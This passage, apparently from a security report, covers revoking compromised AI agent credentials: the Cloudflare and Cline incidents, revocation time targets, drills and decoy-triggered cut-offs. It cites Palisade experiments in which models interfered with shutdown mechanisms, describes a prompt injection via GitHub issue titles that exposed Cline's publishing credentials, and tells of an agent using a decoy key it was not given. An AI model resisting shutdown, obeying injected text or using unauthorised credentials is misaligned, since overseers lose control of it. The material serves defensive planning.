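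Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas later explained in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare had failed to rotate one service token and three service accounts because staff mistakenly believed that nobody used them. On 15 November, an attacker used the token and one of the accounts, which belonged to the planning application Smartsheet, to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database.

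A record of when each credential was last used, and by which service, could have corrected the mistake. Even if the credentials had been unused, that would have been a poor reason to leave them alone, because revoking an unused credential breaks nothing. A team working from an inventory should revoke the apparently unused credentials first and close the incident only when every entry has a confirmed result.

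The attacker had also prepared for revocation. On 16 November they used the Smartsheet account to create an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep access if Cloudflare removed the first one. On 22 November they installed a remote-control tool on the server.

| Event on 23 and 24 November | Time since the alert |
|---|---|
| Automated alert at 16:00 | 0 |
| Staff begin investigating | 12 minutes |
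| Staff deactivate the Smartsheet account | 35 minutes |
| Staff find and deactivate the attacker's new account | 83 minutes |
| Last known activity by the attacker | 18 hours 44 minutes |
| Staff remove the remote-control tool | 19 hours 59 minutes |

Cloudflare revoked the Smartsheet account 35 minutes after this alert, but the account had stayed usable for 36 days after the Okta compromise on 18 October. The 36-day figure is closer to time-to-revoke, because Cloudflare had itself detected the October attack and meant to rotate all the leaked credentials.

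An inventory compiled in October could not have included an account that the attacker created in November. The revocation procedure should therefore include searching the issuers' logs for accounts, keys or permissions created with the compromised credential. Prince and colleagues report that Cloudflare went on to rotate more than 5,000 production credentials, as part of an effort that occupied much of its technical staff until early January. A company that is unsure of its list can replace every credential, but few could do so during an attack.

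### Cline's wrong token

In the second case, Cline, which makes an AI coding agent, knew which token to revoke but deleted a different one. In December 2025, the company began using another agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone could put instructions for that agent in a report's title and, through further steps, reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

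The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline had removed the vulnerable automation and begun rotating credentials. It replaced its tokens for two software marketplaces, but staff deleted the wrong token for npm, a public library of software packages. They then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the page didn't include the exposed one.

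On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. The altered version contained no malicious code, but it installed a separate, legitimate program without permission. Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token about eight hours later.

The eight hours that Cline calls the exposure window measure only how long the altered version was available before the company responded. The token had stayed active for eight days after Cline tried to revoke it. Counting from Khan's first report gives 47 days, but that report concerned a flaw that could expose credentials, and Cline's account doesn't establish when anyone first obtained the token.

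A fingerprint in the inventory would have let staff confirm that they were deleting the right token. The case also weakens the argument for registries connected to an issuer, because an inventory compiled automatically from npm's management page would have omitted the exposed token too. Cline now requires staff to check a revocation against the credential itself, by matching its fingerprint and testing that it no longer works. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, so there are fewer credentials to list.

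### Records that go stale

NewCore's chief executive says a spreadsheet goes stale the day the owner leaves. A connected registry can update some fields automatically, such as which agent identities exist and whether they are active. Entra Diff describes a Microsoft preview policy that notifies owners when an agent has been idle for 60 days, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Other preview policies can require periodic confirmation and a minimum number of sponsors.

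Automatic limits like these can disable agents that are still needed. For example, a 90-day limit could disable a quarterly agent just before its next run. But the owner can re-enable it, which is much easier than dealing with a forgotten agent that an attacker has started using.

The list of dependent services is harder to keep up to date, because the issuer may not know that the billing team relies on the support agent's work. Some outdated fields do more harm than others. An old telephone number for the owner delays the response by a few minutes if there is a deputy, but a missing credential can leave a thief with access after the company has declared the incident over, as happened at Cloudflare. A company with little time for maintenance should therefore keep the list of credentials accurate first.

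### Agents outside the inventory

An inventory can't speed up the revocation of an agent that isn't in it, and 82 per cent of enterprises have unknown agents (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). A responder can at least find out quickly that a key has no record. If the company has already authorised responders to disable unlisted keys after a serious alert, they don't have to spend hours looking for an owner first. This rule only makes sense when the inventory covers most agents, because otherwise it would regularly shut down legitimate work.

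Refusing credentials to unregistered agents would reduce the number of unlisted agents, but strict rules can also increase it. Microsoft has warned that blocking agent identities might lead teams to build agents on generic application accounts, which are harder to recognise. Surapani and colleagues also expect burdensome controls to lead people to hide their agents, and recommend making registration easier than avoiding it. Developers would have a reason to register if the registry gave them a working, narrowly limited credential within a minute.

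### The inventory as a target

A record of every agent, its access and its owner would be useful to an attacker. An intruder at Cloudflare searched the company's wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and read tickets about secret rotation and the response to the Okta breach. An inventory in the same wiki would have been an obvious target.

Keeping actual keys out of the inventory and recording every search of it limit the damage an attacker can do. Permission to edit the inventory needs tighter control than permission to read it, because an attacker who could edit it might hide an agent or shut down hundreds of healthy ones. Connecting the inventory to the issuer increases the potential harm. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) points out that whoever controls a Microsoft blueprint controls all its agent identities, up to 250 in each organisation that uses it.

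A company can let many people suspend an agent but only a few restore one or issue it new credentials. For example, Microsoft's documentation now states that sponsors can disable an agent but need an owner or administrator to re-enable it, according to Entra Diff. Responders also need a protected copy of the inventory outside the identity provider, in case the provider itself is attacked.

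## Choosing a revocation target and testing it

A responder with a complete record of the support agent's credentials still needs to know how quickly they have to stop working. An hour may be too slow, because a thief with an automated tool can do a lot in that time. A company can set a more useful target by deciding how much harm it could accept and working back to a time limit.

### From tolerable harm to a time limit

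If a thief can make v calls a second and the company can accept N harmful calls, access has to end within N ÷ v seconds.

The support agent normally calls the customer database 20 times a minute, but a thief with its token can call it as fast as it allows. At five calls a second, a new one-hour token allows 18,000 calls. If the company can accept only 100 of those calls, it has to cut off access within 20 seconds.

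The acceptable number depends on the worst thing a single call can do, so each permission needs its own limit. The company might choose these:

| Permission | Worst result of one call | Most the company will accept | Time allowed at five calls a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer | One record exposed | 100 records | 20 seconds |
| Change a delivery address | One parcel misdirected | 10 parcels | 2 seconds |
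| Use the model provider | A one-cent charge | $500 | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Export the customer list | Every record exposed | 100 records | None |

No time limit works for the export, because one call exposes every customer. The company should remove that permission or have a person approve each export.

These limits run from the thief's first harmful call, so the time taken to detect the theft counts against them. In the incident described earlier, the alert came four hours after the theft. At five calls a second, a thief could have made 72,000 calls by then and another 27,000 in the 90 minutes after the alert. Faster revocation could have prevented most of the 27,000, but it could not have kept the total to 100 calls.

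If the company can't meet the time limit, it can reduce the thief's speed or the harm each call does. If the database limits each token to the agent's normal 20 calls a minute, the thief needs five minutes to make 100 calls. If it returns only the records of customers with an open ticket, the thief can't read the others.

### Limiting actions instead of minutes

*The Bureaucracy of Speed*, a March 2026 paper by Vladyslav Parakhin of Okta, applies the same arithmetic to the period after an issuer revokes a credential. The number of unauthorised actions possible equals the agent's speed multiplied by the time its credential still works. A one-minute delay allows about 60 requests at human speed, but 6,000 from an agent that makes 100 requests a second.

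Parakhin simulated an agent that synchronises sales records at 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time. The issuer revoked the agent's credential at the start, and the simulation counted the operations that still succeeded.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|
| Token that expires after 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Checks on use, up to 23 ticks apart | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
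| Immediate notification, with a five-tick network delay | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Credential limited to 50 operations | The limit itself | 50 |

If each credential expires after 50 operations, the agent has to ask the issuer for a new one, and the issuer refuses once it has revoked the agent's access. The agent can therefore perform at most 50 operations after revocation, however fast it works.

The results matched the predictions exactly in all ten runs, but this scenario had no randomness, so the simulation could only repeat the arithmetic. The 2,400 was also calculated with a network delay of one tick, but the scenario lists a delay of five ticks, for which the formula gives 2,800. The advantage of the operation limit depends on the number chosen, since a limit of 1,000 could have allowed more operations than immediate notification did.

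The ranking changed in the other two scenarios. In a simulated bank with ten slower agents, immediate notification allowed about 15 unauthorised operations, expiring tokens 30, operation limits 32 and periodic checks 35. In the scenario where unusual behaviour triggered revocation, periodic checks allowed about 11, operation limits 16 and immediate notification 108.

Operation limits would suit the support agent. At its normal 20 calls a minute, a credential limited to 100 calls needs renewing every five minutes, so it creates the same renewal traffic as a five-minute token. After a revocation, a thief making five calls a second could make up to 1,500 more calls with the five-minute token but at most 100 with the limited credential. Lower limits require more frequent renewals. Parakhin estimates that 2 per cent of operations need a renewal at a limit of 50 and 10 per cent at a limit of 10.

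The database has to count the calls, because a thief with a copied token can ignore a counter in the agent's own software. If four systems accept the credential and count separately, the limit of 100 calls becomes 400. Each sub-agent with its own credential adds its own allowance. Until revocation, the limit also doesn't cap the total calls made by a thief who can renew the credential, because each renewal allows another 100.

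Parakhin acknowledges that the model counts actions, not harm, and that an attacker could choose the 50 most damaging operations. The simulations used at most ten agents, so they don't show how the arrangements would perform in a large company.

### How fast attackers move

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move to another system after gaining access, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this interval breakout time. It describes the 2025 average as a 65 per cent increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024.

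A time-to-revoke of 29 minutes would still be too slow to stop an average attacker from breaking out, because breakout time starts when the attacker gets in and time-to-revoke starts only at discovery. The average breakout time should instead be compared with the support agent's whole exposure window of 330 minutes, which is more than 11 times as long.

A thief with the support agent's token may not need to reach another system, because the token already opens the customer database. Fourrier's article for The Hacker News cites an intrusion in which the attacker began copying data within four minutes. CrowdStrike's figures are a year old and cover criminal intrusions in general, not attacks on agents. Attackers with newer AI tools are probably faster. The figures are more useful for checking a target than for choosing one. For example, if a plan requires an hour of meetings before anyone can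 revoke a credential, many attackers will finish before it is revoked.

### Certificate deadlines and the outages they threatened

The CA/Browser Forum (2018), in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, set two deadlines for revoking web certificates. A certificate authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that the private key has been compromised. For some other problems, including misuse of the certificate, it should revoke within 24 hours and must do so within five days. InfoGuard's *Certificate Revocation* describes the same two periods as current. *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate* exempts short-lived certificates from the five-day rule, presumably because they soon expire anyway.

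Certificate authorities have often missed these deadlines. Wilson's (2024) presentation to the forum, *Revocation Timelines*, describes "numerous incidents of delayed revocation" under rules that allow no exceptions.

Mozilla Bugzilla's *Let's Encrypt* (2020) records a complaint from someone who had reported compromised keys to Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority. Let's Encrypt sent automatic acknowledgements at about 07:51 on 5 April and revoked the certificates at 08:19 the next day, about 28 minutes after the 24-hour deadline. The complainant could check this because certificate authorities publish the time of each revocation. Few companies give outsiders a comparable way to check how quickly they revoke an agent's access.

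A large, well-documented case shows that organisations resist fast revocation because it can interrupt services. In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert discovered a flaw in how it had checked who controlled some domains. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers* reports that the flaw affected 83,267 certificates and that the rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke them. DigiCert (2024) said some operators of critical infrastructure couldn't replace their certificates in time without interrupting critical services.

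One customer went to court, and a judge prohibited the revocation about 20 hours after DigiCert notified customers, according to the timeline in Mozilla Bugzilla's *DigiCert* (2024). Less than an hour later, DigiCert decided to delay revocation for up to 120 hours. It revoked all the certificates within that time, according to BTW Media's *DigiCert's revocation deadline turned certificate validation into an uptime accountability test*.

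The cause was a fault in DigiCert's checks, not a known theft, so the delay probably did little harm, whereas immediate revocation could have stopped essential services. A company could likewise set a short target for confirmed misuse of an agent and a longer one for a weakness that nobody appears to have exploited. The longer target gives it time to issue and test new credentials before disabling the old ones, a delay that would be too risky during a theft.

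A shorter target is also easier to accept when staff can take over the work, as they can for the support agent. Cutting off an agent that dispatches ambulances could lead to deaths unless a person or another system can replace it immediately. The company should arrange that replacement before it sets the target.

### Access deadlines on the electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory rules for companies that run the high-voltage grid. Its *CIP-004-7* gives a company 24 hours after dismissing a worker to remove their remote access and unescorted entry to the most important systems. When a worker transfers, the company has until the end of the next calendar day after it decides that they no longer need the access. On the most critical systems, it has 30 days to revoke a leaver's other individual accounts and normally 30 days to change shared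 passwords the leaver knew. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026) has approved a successor standard, but companies have until 2028 to adopt it.

These deadlines apply to people, not software, but the evidence NERC suggests would suit agents well. Its examples pair a dated form with logs or something else showing that the person no longer has access, so a record of the revocation command alone is not enough.

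The 24 hours start at the dismissal even if the grid company hears about it late. *Enforcement Explained*, which Hattery wrote for the regional enforcement body ReliabilityFirst, says that body has seen "many noncompliances" with this rule. In some, a contractor dismissed an employee and didn't tell the grid company for months. A supplier that runs an agent for a customer could cause the same delay, so the contract should set a deadline for the supplier to report a compromise. Hattery warns that notices can arrive late even when contracts require prompt ones, and suggests weekly checks for access that nobody is using.

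Hornick and Wang (2024), in *Enforcement Webinar*, show about 400 violations of the access revocation requirement since 2019, making it the fourth most violated of NERC's requirements. That total includes late password changes. It doesn't give a failure rate, which would require the number of departures and transfers. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that most of the security processes auditors examined met the mandatory rules.

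Neither industry's 24-hour deadline is short enough for the support agent, because a thief making five calls a second could make 432,000 calls in a day. A draft standard for agents from AEGIS (2026), a small initiative, is much stricter. It would require an emergency cut-off to take effect everywhere within 60 seconds and operators to publish their maximum delay for all revocations. The thief could still make 300 calls in that time. The draft also contradicts its own 60-second allowance by banning the use of a revoked credential for any action not yet completed at the moment of revocation.

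### Running a drill

A company can find out whether it meets its target by revoking a test agent's access and continuing to use the credentials. The test agent needs the same kinds of credential as the support agent, on the same production systems, but access only to invented records. The test then runs as follows:

1. Copy the credentials to a separate machine, which plays the thief. Shutting down the agent then won't stop the calls.
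2. Renew the access token just before the test, because a fresh token lasts longest.
3. Have the agent start a sub-agent and schedule a harmless job for later.
4. Call every system once a second from the separate machine, and keep trying to renew the token.
5. Revoke the agent's access with the written procedure and note the time.
6. Continue past the first refusal, until the longest token has expired and the scheduled job was due to run.
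7. Record the last successful action on each system.

Suppose the responder finishes the revocation procedure at 10:00:00 and the drill gives these results:

| System | Last success | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 10:00:08 | 8 seconds |
| File storage | 10:00:42 | 42 seconds |
| Customer database | 10:58:59 | Almost 59 minutes |
| Scheduled job in the database | 12:00:00 | 2 hours |

The result of the drill is two hours, because the old authority could still change the database at noon. The table also shows that the company needs to fix how the database handles existing tokens and scheduled jobs.

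This drill measures only propagation. To include triage and the owner's decision, the company has to trigger a realistic alert without warning, preferably when the owner is away. It can also test detection by leaving a decoy key in a chat channel and timing how long the team takes to notice when someone uses it. Fourrier's article for The Hacker News reports that 28 per cent of the secrets incidents in GitGuardian's data began outside source code, in places such as chat and ticketing systems, so a drill that always starts with a leaked code file would miss a common case.

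Ten successful drills are weaker evidence than they seem. If revocation failed 26 per cent of the time, ten independent drills would still all succeed about one time in 20. Thirty successes in a row would rule out failure rates above roughly 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Software changes can also make old results irrelevant, so a company should repeat the drill after any change to how agents sign in or start sub-agents.

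Kelly, in *AI Agent Kill Switches*, compares an untested cut-off to a backup that nobody has tried to restore. Faults in a policy check that runs on every call soon become apparent, but a revocation command can stop working without anyone noticing. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a vendor of such controls, cites a survey in which only 5 per cent of security leaders felt confident that they could contain a compromised agent. Kelly attributes this low confidence mostly to a lack of testing, which is plausible, though the reported figure doesn't establish the reason.

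A drill should also assume that the agent won't cooperate, so asking it to stop is a poor test of whether the company can stop it. Kelly reports experiments by Palisade Research in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 per cent of trials, even after being explicitly told not to.

Certificate authorities must now also keep a plan for revoking many certificates at once and test it every year, under the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025). From December 2025, they had to confirm that they had such a plan. The template in *Mass Revocation Incident Preparation and Testing Plan* lets them meet the testing requirement with a discussion exercise or a simulation. An earlier proposal, discussed in Wilson's *MRSP 3.0* (2024), would have required them to revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days.

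Having a mass revocation plan doesn't guarantee timely revocation. Mozilla Bugzilla's *SHECA* (2025) describes a late revocation by the certificate authority SHECA that affected 6,920 certificates. SHECA said it was following its plan, but 1,391 of the certificates were still valid when it filed the report.

The proposal for random live tests is worth copying for agents, because a team can't prepare the chosen agent in advance and a real agent has dependencies that a test agent lacks. The company should start with agents whose work is easy for staff to take over.

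### Automatic revocation and its mistakes

A 20-second target leaves no time for a person to read an alert, so software has to cut off access automatically. Ghifiardi (2026) tested this in *Optional Traps* with decoys, including fake credentials that no legitimate program should need.

In a test on Google Cloud, an attacking program that held a valid key logged in to a decoy server. The login triggered an alert, and a gateway then blocked the program. The program received its first refusal at most 303 milliseconds after the login began, which is enough time for one or two calls at five calls a second. A legitimate program using the same gateway completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single run, although an earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds.

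Cutting off an attacker this way takes longer if the attacker doesn't use the decoy immediately. In a later test with several AI agents, the gateway blocked three attackers between 39 and 59 seconds after giving them a decoy key. An attacker making five calls a second could have made about 200 to 300 calls in that time.

An attacker may also ignore the decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's early tests, an AI agent found a real leaked key, never touched the decoys beside it and copied the protected records in six calls. When a decoy key replaced the real one, the gateway detected and blocked the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. None of those attackers obtained the records. Neither did any attacker in 20 sessions where Ghifiardi had removed the leak and added no decoy, so fixing the leak prevented the theft and the decoy only improved detection.

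The gateway blocked only the client that used the decoy, so someone would still have to revoke that client's valid key in case other copies existed.

The most important result for automatic revocation was that a legitimate agent lost its access because it chose to use a decoy key it came across, even though its instructions contained the correct key. In another run, a legitimate agent saw the decoy and didn't use it. The study had too few runs, and its models were too small (4 and 9.7 billion parameters), to show how often current commercial agents would use a decoy. But it shows that an AI agent's use of a decoy doesn't prove bad intent. An attacker might plant a decoy key in a support ticket to trick a legitimate agent into using it and losing access.

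Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms because real compromises are rare. Suppose a company has 200 agents, and its detector wrongly flags each one once every 1,000 days on average. That produces 73 mistaken cut-offs a year. If the detector also catches two real compromises, only 2 of its 75 cut-offs are correct. Automatic revocation is still worthwhile if each correct cut-off prevents more than about 37 times the harm that a mistaken one causes.

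The company can lower that threshold by making mistakes less harmful. Ghifiardi recommends limited, reversible responses and used a 15-minute block on one client. For the support agent, the database could suspend customer lookups after a decoy alert while the agent continued drafting replies. But if nobody reviews the alert within 15 minutes, a thief gets the access back. Permissions that could allow serious harm should stay suspended until a person restores them, so the company needs someone available at night.

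### How teams can game the target

A team under pressure to meet a target can improve its figure without making the company safer. The simplest ways are to start the clock late and to leave out open cases. The team can also add easy cases. Suppose it revoked five exposed credentials in 10, 30, 60, 300 and 2,880 minutes, for a median of 60 minutes. If it also leaks six worthless test keys and revokes each within a minute, the median of all 11 cases falls to a minute or less.

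The team could also improve the figure by looking for fewer leaks, making its detector less sensitive so that only obvious cases start the clock, or dropping a difficult agent from the inventory. Cutting off agents unnecessarily could improve it too, since each cut-off would count as a fast revocation.

The grid's enforcement system offers a partial answer. Hornick and Wang show that companies reported or logged most violations of NERC's rules themselves, while audits found only 12 per cent. Regulators handled 64 per cent of cases as minimal-risk exceptions, which they don't count against a company when setting later penalties. A company with revocation targets could similarly avoid punishing teams that report missing them. WECC, the western region's enforcement body, lists strong internal controls among the factors behind frequent self-reporting in its *Oversight Trends Update* (2026), so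 a high number of self-reports isn't necessarily a bad sign.

It also helps if the people who measure the result aren't the ones who have to meet the target. Auditors could randomly choose agents for drills and calculate revocation times from the systems' logs.

### What to report together

In the article for The Hacker News, Fourrier suggests that boards see how long exposed credentials stay valid, how many have no owner and how quickly the company can revoke access without disrupting its work. Those are useful measures, but they omit agents that the company doesn't know about. A short report could include the following:

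| Measure | Example | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that met the target, with the number and age of open cases | 6 of 10, with two open for more than 30 days | Forgotten credentials behind a good median |
| Detection time | 240 minutes | Harm done before time-to-revoke starts |
| Successful calls between the alert and the end of access | 27,000 | Fast misuse during a short delay |
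| Slowest system in the latest drill | Scheduled database job, 2 hours | Access that survives the issuer's revocation |
| Mistaken cut-offs and the service time lost | Three, costing 40 minutes | Speed gained by disrupting legitimate work |
| Coverage, with the method used to estimate it | 83 per cent, from two searches | Agents that the other figures leave out |

Coverage limits what the other measures can show. If a company's inventory covers 83 per cent of its agents and the company can cut off 95 per cent of those in time, it can cut off about 79 per cent of all its agents in time. The rest include every agent missing from the inventory, and the company has no tested procedure for those.
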